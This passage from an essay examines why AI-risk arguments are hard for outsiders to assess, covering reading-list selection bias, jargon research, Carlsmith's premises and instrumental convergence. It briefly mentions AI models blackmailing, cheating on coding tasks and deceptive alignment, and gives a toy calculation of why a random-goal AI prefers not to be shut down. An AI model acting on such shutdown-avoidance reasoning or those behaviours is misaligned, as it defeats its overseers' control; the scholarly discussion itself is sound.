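Kruel asked why so few prominent experts shared the institute's alarm, while Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, asks why the people who know the arguments best find them so convincing. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, took the danger seriously and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%. But he noticed that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments for the risk, while no community had spent as long looking for counterarguments. An honest newcomer who compares the best arguments on each side will therefore find the case for the risk much better developed.

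A colleague of Sempere's compared this to Christian apologists and Marxists, who often feel that they have answered every common objection and that their opponents have never heard the answers. The colleague conceded that defenders of evolution had a similar set of answers for creationists and were right. The side that dominates a one-sided debate may therefore be right, but its dominance is poor evidence that it is.

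The imbalance persists because sceptics have little reason to correct it. A neuroscientist who puts the risk at one in a million will go back to neuroscience, and will probably give a poor answer if asked for reasons on the spot. Kruel saw this happen in 2010 when he wrote to outside experts. One replied that the institute was a cult and that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. The second claim was apparently false, and the reply contained almost no argument. Insiders could reasonably ignore it, but they could learn little from it about how good a case the expert could have made after a year's work.

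Sempere also describes AI safety advocates who say that every newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting the argument, and that they can persuade each one by addressing it. Suppose twenty newcomers each have a different objection, and each objection has a 10% chance of being sound. The advocate is right to expect to win any one conversation. But if the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. One sound objection might not defeat the case for concern, but it could well lower a very high estimate of the risk. The newcomers never meet to combine their objections, and the advocate remembers winning all twenty arguments.

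Required reading adds another bias by selecting for people who already find the case plausible. Suppose 1,000 able outsiders hear the case for AI risk for the first time, and 100 find it plausible. If 30% of those 100 finish the recommended reading, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the finishers include 30 people from the first group and 18 from the second. If the reading changes nobody's mind, 62.5% of the 48 finishers find the case plausible, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. A LessWrong member who met all 48 could truthfully report that most people who do the reading agree.

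The odds of belief start at 1 to 9. If believers are fifteen times as likely to finish, the odds among finishers are 15 to 9, so 62.5% of finishers believe. Nobody knows how much more likely believers really are to finish, and the result depends heavily on that ratio. If they were only twice as likely, 18% of finishers would believe. They would have to be nine times as likely to make up half.

Long reading lists make it more likely that sympathetic readers will finish at many times the rate of sceptical ones. Suppose sympathetic readers have a 95.5% chance of getting through each part of the Sequences book, and sceptical readers an 86% chance. About 30% of sympathetic readers and 2% of sceptical ones would then finish all twenty-six parts, as in the example. If the list had only three such parts, 87% of sympathetic readers and 64% of sceptical ones would finish, and only 13% of the finishers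 would be believers. A short list therefore gives a much better idea of how the reading affects people's opinions.

The share of believers among people who finish the reading cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, because all three cases in the table start with the same 1,000 people and end with a 62.5% share.

| What the reading does | Initial believers who finish | Initial sceptics who finish | Changes of mind | Believers among finishers |
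|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody's mind | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | None | 30 of 48 |
| Persuades most sceptics who finish | 8 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 42 sceptics become believers | 50 of 80 |
| Puts some believers off | 30 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 5 believers become sceptics | 25 of 40 |

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask people their opinion before and after the reading, and include those who gave up. A better study would choose some of the sceptics at random, pay them to finish, and compare them with the rest. It would also help to give another group the best critical writing, because a skilful author can persuade people of something false. A one-time survey, however large, cannot separate these cases. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI experts' familiarity with safety concepts correlates with their view of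 the risk, and suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But experts who were already worried may have read more.

Philosophy of religion has a similar pattern. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, a little over 70% of specialists accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Few atheists change their minds when they learn this, because they suppose that believers are much more likely to take up the subject. That probably explains much of the gap. An atheist who reasons this way about theology should be willing to consider the same explanation for agreement among AI safety researchers.

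The parallel does not show that the specialists are wrong in either case. Nearly all evolutionary biologists accept evolution, partly because few creationists study biology. Their agreement still deserves trust because people in other fields would notice if the theory were badly wrong, as they would with calculus. Where outsiders cannot check a field in this way, agreement among people who chose the subject deserves much less trust.

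### When "read more" is a bad answer

A biased group of readers might still have a good reply to a particular critic. Philosophers and scientists have described several ways people can appeal to learning instead of answering a critic. Opponents of the Sequences use all of these descriptions, though each also fits some sound science.

In 2006 the biologist P. Z. Myers wrote a parody called "The Courtier's Reply" in response to reviewers who complained that Richard Dawkins had written *The God Delusion* without knowing enough theology. In it, a courtier defends the naked emperor of Andersen's story by protesting that Dawkins has not studied the learned works on the emperor's boots and hats. Those works all assume that the emperor is dressed, so they can't be used to refute someone who says he is naked.

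The parody fits when a critic disputes an assumption that the recommended texts share but do not defend. For example, a critic might doubt that future AI systems will pursue any goal persistently. An essay on why training might produce such systems would address that doubt, but one that only describes what they would do would not. Yudkowsky's advice that Kruel read about quantum mechanics comes close to the courtier's, since the question was whether to trust the institute about AI. Yudkowsky wanted to show how well he reasoned, but people who reason well about physics can be wrong about AI.

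A creationist could make the same accusation against biologists. One who says that nobody has found a transitional fossil will be told to read some palaeontology, and might call this a Courtier's Reply. But palaeontologists can point to a specific answer in that literature, such as *Tiktaalik*, a fish about 375 million years old with some features of land animals. A defender of AI risk arguments is in the same position if they can name the relevant essay and explain in a sentence how it meets the objection. If they can name only the whole collection, they may still be right, but they have given the critic no reason to think so.

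A more serious charge is that defenders have made their claims impossible to criticise. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman (2011) use the term "immunizing strategy" for an argument that people use to protect a set of beliefs from evidence or criticism, and "epistemic defence mechanism" for protection that is part of the beliefs themselves. For example, a psychoanalyst might explain a patient's doubts about psychoanalysis as unconscious resistance. The psychoanalyst can answer any doubt this way, so the answer is not evidence for or against psychoanalysis.

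Inferential distance can work in the same way. Outsiders find many incorrect conclusions absurd, as well as correct but unfamiliar ones. If insiders attribute all disbelief to inferential distance, they will discount it whether or not the conclusion is correct. One commenter told Kruel in 2010 that Yudkowsky had worked on these questions for many years, so some of his statements were bound to seem bizarre to someone without the education to judge them. The same defense could be made of almost any eccentric who has worked on something for a long time.

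Scientists also protect their theories, sometimes with excellent results. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the orbit without it. Le Verrier's defence was legitimate both times because he said where to look, so others could find out whether he was wrong.

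A defender who says critics misunderstand an argument can meet a similar standard by stating in advance what a critic would have to explain correctly to count as understanding the argument and still rejecting it. If nobody who rejects the argument could ever qualify, the defender is using "understands" to mean "agrees".

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2010) described how obscure writing can earn its author more respect, which he called the guru effect. Readers normally treat obscurity as a fault. But if they already trust an author, they assume that a passage they cannot follow was worth writing and that its difficulty is a sign of depth. They work hard to find a meaning and credit the author with whatever they find. When they see other readers doing the same, they take it as further evidence that the author is profound.

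Yudkowsky is an odd target for this charge, because most of his essays are conversational and full of stories. The length of the collection seems to explain the effect better than its style does. A reader who notices a gap in an argument can assume that the missing part is somewhere in the several hundred thousand words they haven't read. Readers of shorter texts can also defer too much. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post by someone who wants the field to recruit more carefully, warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts, notice their own confusion, and accept the conclusions anyway.

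Deferring to authors whose work is hard to follow is often sensible. Most people who believe that black holes exist could not understand the mathematics, and they are right to trust physicists. But physics students learn to do the calculations themselves, and some would like to prove a famous professor wrong. When Kruel's commenter called Yudkowsky one of the smartest people on the planet, Kruel asked how anyone could judge that without being as smart. In physics this is possible because a person of ordinary ability can check a prediction that only a brilliant person could have made. Claims about superhuman AI are harder to check, though experiments on existing systems help.

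### "No standard argument to respond to"

Critics who are willing to read still need to know which text to answer. In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, replied to critics who say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to one. They still had trouble identifying its premises, because nearly every chapter either begins with a parable or is a story. The chapter with the main argument includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

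A critic can manage a large literature if its authors agree on what it proves. Mathematicians needed thousands of pages to classify the finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks in algebra, but they agree on the resulting list. Anyone who found a missing group could refute them without reading the proof. A critic can also manage a short text with no agreed interpretation, such as a two-page manifesto, by answering each reading in turn.

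A critic who faces both problems has no good option. If the critic writes a summary of the AI risk case, defenders can say that nobody holds that view. If the critic answers one author, people who prefer another are unaffected. Answering every version would take months, and new ones would appear in the meantime. Even if every defender sincerely holds a definite view and is ready to defend it, the community will still be almost impossible to refute. In Boudry and Braeckman's terms, this is a defence mechanism that nobody designed.

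Critics who use the versions that do exist can also face social pressure to treat disputes about their method as settled. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for AI risk into steps so that readers could give each one a probability. Sempere observes that this method tends to produce lower estimates of the risk, and that Soares had argued it is biased. Soares could be right, but Sempere thought he should give some weight to both possibilities and felt social pressure not to.

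Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that no evidence could count against. In their book and its online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when today's AI systems act friendly, this reveals little about their motives, because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings biscuits to the office, since a poisoner would also bring biscuits.

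Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable point, because behaviour that a safe and a dangerous system would show equally often is no evidence either way. But they also list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say their theory predicts, including blackmail by an AI model and cheating on programming tasks. By the rule of conservation of expected evidence, good behaviour must count against the theory, though it can be weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Suppose a test would reveal misbehaviour 40% of the time if the theory is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of the theory by 4, and good behaviour multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

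The charge of unfalsifiability has a weakness. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems, but also that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. Both claims can be true only if the theory has two versions, a natural one that conflicts with the evidence and a cautious one that avoids the conflict. That would clearly be an immunizing strategy, but to prove it, a critic would need earlier statements in which Yudkowsky or Soares committed themselves to the natural version. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their past claims or had always been vague.

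When somebody copied the essay to the effective altruism forum, one reader replied that in the Sequences Yudkowsky had, "unsurprisingly", anticipated the insistence that only empirical evidence counts, and linked to LessWrong's page on "logical rudeness". The philosopher Peter Suber used that phrase in the 1980s for the habit of defending a theory by explaining its critics away. Yudkowsky may have discussed the issue, but the reader did not explain what Yudkowsky's answer was.

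Another reader answered the charge directly, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems become very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance. When researchers do produce such behaviour in experiments, sceptics dismiss the experiments as artificial. These sceptics are open to the same charge, because rejecting theory for lack of experiments, and experiments for being artificial, also makes a belief immune to evidence. A third commenter wished that Barnett and colleagues had tried to strengthen the argument before refuting it. The person who posted the essay admitted not having read the book.

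Defenders of the field can reply that an active area of research rarely has a standard argument. Physicists disagree about what dark matter is, and few people accuse them of avoiding criticism. AI safety researchers disagree about how AI systems will develop and which failures are likely, and an official statement of the argument might only hide these disagreements. A single chain of premises would also misrepresent a case made up of several alternative arguments.

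This is a good defence of disagreement among researchers, but it does not fully answer Kruel's request. Physicists who disagree about dark matter can still agree on a short list of observations it must explain. Climate scientists argue about clouds and ice sheets, yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarizes for policymakers what the evidence supports and how confident its authors are. People who want governments to restrict a technology should give the public something similar. If they cannot agree on one argument, they could publish the three or four main ones and name the people who endorse each, so that a critic who refuted one would know who ought to change their mind.

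## The case for restating the arguments in ordinary language

Supporters of restating AI risk arguments in ordinary language think that anyone who wants outsiders to accept a claim, or to change the law because of it, should state it in words that outsiders can check. They don't usually want to abolish the concepts, and many of them use the jargon every day with colleagues. But with a required reading list, each critic has to work out an unfamiliar argument separately, whereas the people making the argument would have to restate it only once.

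### Who should do the translating

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) put this case to alignment researchers outside universities. The post condenses a few conversations in which he urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They told him that they were too busy, that nobody wanted to do it, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger answered that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that researchers who could not write the papers could learn or hire help. He ended by suggesting that funders make their money conditional on work that outsiders can follow. He calls the dialogue "stylized", so it is not evidence of how common each reason was.

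Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that leaving research unpublished puts a "moat" around it, so that newcomers have to approach the people who did the work and nobody more skilled shows that it is wrong. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post for free, and that the tedium of academic publishing is enough to explain the reluctance to publish. Krueger replied that he was describing an effect, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

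Specialized jargon makes the arguments harder for outsiders to criticize, whatever the reason for using it. One commenter showed forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they could not call an article wrong because they were unsure what it meant. Another, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning, disliked the academic style but often found research on LessWrong harder to understand.

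A participant in the same discussion described publication as a public good, meaning that the author does the work and other people get most of the benefit. If a restatement takes its author 20 hours and saves each outside reader one hour, it wastes time with five readers but saves 480 hours overall with 500. The author gets none of those hours back, so authors will write too few restatements even if everybody is honest about the time involved. This is a good argument for having funders pay for them.

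A researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment disagreed. They thought that preparing conference papers would cut the amount of research on some projects by half or more. By analogy, they wanted climate modellers to spend most of their time on climate models, talking to other modellers in jargon, and expected popular writers and interested outsiders to spread the results. That works for climate science because people write the summaries. Alexander Kruel had to ask for a summary about AI in 2010, and critics were still complaining fifteen years later that no standard version existed. The researcher wrote some technical posts and some accessible ones, which seems the sensible compromise, since an argument for restricting a whole industry should make sense to an economist even if a note to collaborators need not.

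Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum add that restating an argument in plain language also helps the person making it. One of them noticed that people disagreed more often when they heard an idea without jargon. Newcomers who don't know a term tend to nod along, and a vague term can hide disagreement even between people who use it. The writer's example was "factory farming is a neglected cause area", which can have at least five meanings. "Alignment is unsolved" is also ambiguous. It might mean that today's chatbots sometimes misbehave, or that today's methods would fail on much more capable systems. A critic could accept one claim and reject the other. The writer suggested that members of a group spend five or ten minutes writing down what common terms mean, then compare answers to find such differences. A reader replied that polls of their own social media followers had consistently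 favoured more jargon, but conceded that these followers were a biased sample.

In July 2026, Navaie proposed norms for AI safety research that include eight principles, none of which calls for plain language. The proposal itself contains jargon that would need translating, such as "P2b-lite". But it would also shift work from critics to the people making claims, by requiring researchers to label conjectures, say what a claim does and does not imply, and name findings that would count against it. Reviewers would score each principle from 0 to 2, using only what they could verify in the paper and linked materials. Exploratory work would face light requirements, while claims used to justify releasing an AI system would have to meet all eight principles. These rules would help critics in a way that plain wording cannot, because a clear claim may still offer no way to test it.

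### What jargon does to readers

Most experiments on jargon have tested members of the public. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, recruited 650 American adults online. Each read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions of the same length in simpler words. Some of those who read the jargon could see a term's definition by moving the mouse over it.

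The jargon versions averaged 4.57 on a seven-point scale of how easy the text was to process, and the plain versions averaged 5.27. Offering definitions of the jargon made no detectable difference, even though the definitions used the same words as the plain versions. But participants had to interrupt their reading to see a definition, and some may not have bothered.

People who found the text harder also resisted it more. They were more likely to say that the messages were not credible or were meant to pressure them, and they saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues estimate that jargon, by making the text harder and so increasing resistance, lowered support by only 0.08 of a point, and they cannot be sure that difficulty caused the resistance. Definitions had some effect, since people who could see them were about 0.22 of a point more supportive.

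Shulman, Dixon and colleagues' *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020) analysed other answers from the same 650 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), one group read that a surgical robot works through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the other read that its programming makes its movements more precise and less shaky. The people who read jargon were less interested in science, and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Defining the terms did not help here either. People who feel unqualified to discuss a subject are unlikely to object to anything said about it.

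Jargon can also make a bad explanation look better. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read an explanation of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. The circular version said only that crushing them can result in visible light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, which told a layperson nothing more, raised the average satisfaction rating for such circular explanations from about 2.8 to 3.5. Invented terms had a similar effect. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it.

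Adding jargon to complete explanations, however, made no detectable difference to how satisfying people found them, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less satisfying. If this carries over to arguments about AI, plain language should make good arguments more convincing and empty ones less so, and anyone confident in an argument should want to restate it plainly.

### Do the results apply to experts?

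A computer scientist who has set out to refute an argument will not give up because a paragraph is tiring to read. Experts also know some of the vocabulary already and may dislike having it explained to them. Shulman told the university that jargon is appropriate for scientific audiences. The experiments measured interest, resistance and satisfaction, which are weak evidence of whether a critic's objections would be good.

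Studies of citations come closer, because the readers are researchers. *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examined 21,486 articles about caves, a subject studied across several disciplines. Articles with more jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the articles with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title. But articles on narrow topics probably need more technical terms and interest fewer people, so jargon may not explain the difference. By contrast, *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared the style of abstracts with their citation counts and found that following half the usual writing advice, including advice about brevity and clarity, was associated with fewer citations.

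*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) helps explain the disagreement, using a measure of jargon in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. Jargon was associated with more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but nearly always with less influence on other disciplines. This last result is the most relevant to AI risk because outside critics are readers from other disciplines. However, it is only a correlation, and a paper can have many citations from other fields without any coming from a serious critic.

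### Three restatements and their critics

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for machine learning researchers. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess because its reward depended on seeing no mess. They also discussed how to supervise a system when people can check its work only occasionally, how to let it experiment without doing damage, and how to prepare it for situations unlike its training. A researcher could start work on any of these problems without having heard of orthogonality. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios such as superintelligence.

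Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe criticised this framing in 2020, in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited". They looked at real failures and found that the original paper's vocabulary described some of them well but left out much of the social setting, including the people and organisations that use AI systems.

People who worry about extinction can object that the plain-language version loses the main point. A reader could accept the whole cleaning robot example and conclude only that robots need better testing. A commenter on the effective altruism forum argued that people who accept a milder version of AI risk may reasonably choose milder remedies. For instance, a company might keep a simpler system ready to replace one that misbehaves, which would do little against an AI that could stop anyone from replacing it. The commenter guessed that about 50 people in the world could make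 the argument sound less strange without changing it. Another participant thought it would be misleading to talk about milder harms when the speaker fears something much worse.

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spells out each step of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The report has its own jargon, such as "APS systems" for AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand what power would let them do. But Carlsmith defines these terms in the report, so a critic can understand them without other reading.

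He divided the argument into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six numbers gives his estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The table shows his estimates and those of two imaginary readers who disagree with him about a single premise.

| Premise, in shortened form | Carlsmith (2021) | Reader who doubts that safety is much harder | Reader who is fairly sure that it is |
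|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
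| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.3% | 10.3% |

A machine learning researcher might have technical reasons to think that safe systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 10% would lower the total from about 5% to 1.3%. The later numbers can stay the same, because each already assumes that the earlier premises are true. A defender of the argument then knows which claim to support, and can't simply tell the researcher to read more. Someone who thinks that progress since 2021 has made the first premise 95% likely would instead raise the total to 7.5%. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

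The total does not include catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, so a critic who rejects a premise has not answered every argument for concern. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers and AI safety researchers to review the report, including Nate Soares, who considers Carlsmith's method biased. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Soares put it at 77% or more, nearly four million times as high. Numbering the premises did not lead the reviewers to agree, but it made it easier to find where they disagreed, which is very hard to do when comparing two long essays.

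Richard Ngo posted "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" in 2022, then rewrote it with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann to reach machine learning researchers. They argue that the usual ways of training AI systems could produce deceptive alignment and unintended goals that make gaining power useful, and they connect these claims to published experiments where they can. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

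An obvious objection to the paper is that much of it speculates about future systems. Ngo and colleagues expected this and included a note defending "pre-formal conjectures", ideas that researchers cannot yet state precisely enough to test. Still, a critic who calls a claim speculative has at least understood it, unlike the readers who could not tell whether a forum article was wrong. The paper does add to the jargon with the term "situationally-aware reward hacking".

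Some restatements are much shorter. Navaie summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint as having four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, companies competing for profit make the danger worse, and prudence requires precaution. None of these mentions orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Flint's argument is easy to follow and to attack, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, since a person could accept all four premises and still think extinction very unlikely. Anyone who offers a restatement, whether a short essay or a popular book such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, should therefore say whether it contains their real reasons. Otherwise a critic may refute it and then learn that the real argument is somewhere else.

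### Glossaries and chatbots

In 2024 LessWrong tried to automate some of the work of explaining jargon. When an established author saved a draft, the site used the chatbot Claude to find and define terms that readers might not know. Authors could approve or edit the definitions, and readers saw the approved ones by hovering over a term. Readers could also choose to see unapproved definitions. The team member who announced the feature argued that speed mattered, because asking a chatbot in another window takes five to ten seconds and hovering takes less than one.

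Some of the definitions were poor. One explained "Bayesian reinforcement learning" as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning, much like the circular explanations Cruz and Lombrozo tested. One user objected that nobody means the words an AI produces, so nobody is responsible for them. The team member replied that the LessWrong team would be responsible, but the user thought that only an author who had approved a definition could vouch for it. The team soon turned the feature off because some people kept private drafts on the site and would not have wanted LessWrong to send them to Claude.

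Song, Au and colleagues (2026), in *ParseJargon*, tested a similar idea for online meetings. Their software displays short definitions of technical terms as people speak. It can also use a one-sentence description of a listener's education or job to leave out terms the listener probably knows. Seven employees of a technology company each watched recordings of the others' ten-minute presentations, two with no definitions, two with the same definitions for everyone and two with personalised definitions. They rated each one on a five-point scale.

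| Average result | No help | Same definitions for everyone | Personalised definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their own understanding | 3.07 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Engagement | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| Perceived value of the work | 3.57 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Terms defined per presentation | none | 22.6 | 9.7 |
| Share of definitions that viewers found helpful | none shown | 47% | 78% |

Both kinds of definition raised people's confidence that they had understood, and personalised ones raised it more. Song and colleagues also say that giving everyone the same definitions harmed engagement, but their tests do not support this. Neither the fall in engagement with general definitions nor the rise with personalised ones was statistically significant compared with no help. In interviews, six of the seven participants said there were too many general definitions, and one found them "offensive"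 because the software assumed they knew nothing. Because all seven participants came from one company, the experiment is no more than a promising trial of the software. *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper, describes a version that also learns from listeners' feedback.

Language models have probably removed most of the effort of looking words up. Any critic can now paste a paragraph from the Alignment Forum into a chatbot and ask it to restate the paragraph in terms that a statistician or a lawyer would understand. Chatbots help less with familiar words that have specialized senses, such as "alignment", because critics may not think to look them up. Lucy and colleagues found that "bias" also has distinct senses in statistics, climatology and the study of electronic devices that use light.

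Readers may also know what a term means and still not follow how people use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) gives the example of "glass crack growth rate", which means how quickly cracks grow in glass. The short form doesn't show how the words relate to each other, and newcomers also have to learn the assumptions behind a field's terms. The AI term "instrumental convergence" similarly leaves out the condition that a system pursues a goal persistently. A good chatbot can supply that condition, but it may not do so unless somebody asks the right question.

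Even a perfect translation by a chatbot does not commit anyone to a position. If a critic refutes Claude's summary of the case for AI risk, Yudkowsky can truthfully say that he never wrote it. If he had approved the summary, he would have to defend it or change it. Chatbots make it much easier for advocates to restate their arguments, because they can correct a draft instead of writing one, but the advocates themselves, not their critics, still have to check the draft and publicly endorse it.

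### When a short definition misleads

The most interesting objection to restating the arguments in ordinary language is that it can leave people wrongly thinking they understand them. In a 2022 LessWrong post, the writer Duncan Sabien coined the word "sazen" for a phrase that summarises an idea accurately but does not contain enough to recreate it or tell it apart from similar ideas. A sazen works well as a reminder for people who already know the idea. Newcomers may mistake it for the whole idea, and because the phrase is clear, they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

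MIRI, for example, briefly defines orthogonality as the idea that AIs "are not automatically nice". Insiders will remember the full thesis, but a newcomer could easily think this means that AIs will probably be nasty, and then attack a claim that isn't part of the thesis.

*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* provides some evidence against the more general fear that simple language makes people overconfident. It found that avoiding jargon did not necessarily lead readers to overrate their ability to judge what they read, and that it could increase trust in scientists. This answers only part of Sabien's objection, since readers can be suitably modest about their judgement and still misunderstand a term. The ParseJargon experiment cannot settle the matter either, because it measured people's confidence but not their understanding.

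Jargon also produces false confidence, as it did in the people who were satisfied by an explanation that mentioned colliding leptons. Cruz and Lombrozo found that it helps to ask people to write their own explanation. After trying, participants rated the circular explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower. A similar test would work for definitions. An author could tell readers that AIs are not automatically nice, then ask whether this makes a hostile AI likely. If many say yes, the author can add a sentence to fix the definition.

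Sabien's objection applies to short definitions, but a restatement in ordinary language can include every condition and exception if the author is willing to write at greater length, as Carlsmith was. The case for AI risk is mostly a series of claims about what machines and their makers will do, so understanding it should not depend on experience in the way that learning to swim or seeing the point of a proverb can. A defender who thinks a careful ten-page account leaves out something essential should be able to say what is missing and which of the claims it would change.

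## Are the terms precise and neutral?

People who want to keep the jargon usually say that everyday words would be less precise. That may be true of only some terms, so each one needs testing. Yudkowsky described a good test in *Taboo Your Words*, a Sequences essay from February 2008. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it. They agree about everything that happens in the forest.

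The same exercise can expose a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested that futurists who all expect artificial intelligence within thirty years might find that they expected quite different things if they had to do without words like "computers" or "think".

A reasonable standard for a technical term has three parts:

- People who use the term agree about clear cases, even if they argue about borderline ones.
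- The term excludes something.
- An argument that uses the term still works when someone replaces the term with its definition.

Replacing a term with its definition exposes words that change meaning partway through an argument. Yudkowsky would go further and drop a troublesome word, describing "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead, because a definition can be as vague as the word it defines. But the standard doesn't require perfect precision. "Species" is a useful word even though biologists argue about where some species end and others begin.

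### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims, one about what would help agents reach their goals and one about what they will therefore probably do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. The last column of the table adapts his comparison with people and money.

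| Thorstad's name | The claim | A similar claim about people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realization | Certain things would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would do enormous harm to get more money |

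Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, showing that power is useful does not establish that AI systems will seize it.

Several researchers have defined these terms mathematically. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem, which applies to agents that maximise reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent faces a series of choices and chance events and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by assigning its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if an agent with random final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it.

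A toy example shows why staying in operation tends to qualify. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose freely among outcomes B, C and D. If its preferences are random and it is never indifferent, each outcome has a one in four chance of being its favourite, so

P(staying on is better) = P(its favourite is B, C or D) = 3/4.

Suppose an AI system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among n others. If its goal is random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers, the probability that it prefers to stay on is n/(n + 1). A critic can see what this calculation assumes and object, for instance, that developers do not give AI systems random goals. The calculation also doesn't show that staying on would hurt anyone.

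Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents will pursue power by default, but that it may not predict very much. If an agent must choose between money and political allies, it may be impossible to say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad argues that Turner's theorem does not establish catastrophic goal pursuit. Critics and defenders could hardly argue about these points if the term were meaningless. "Instrumental convergence" passes the test, provided that people say which of the three claims they mean.

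### Outside view

"Outside view" also began with a definite meaning. It meant predicting an outcome from statistics on similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, would ask how long other people's kitchens took. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting, and there is good evidence that it helps.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, listed things he had heard people call an "outside view". They included extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts and feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He made a similar list for "inside view", which is supposed to be the opposite. Both lists included some form of extending a trend, as well as one model of when advanced AI will arrive.

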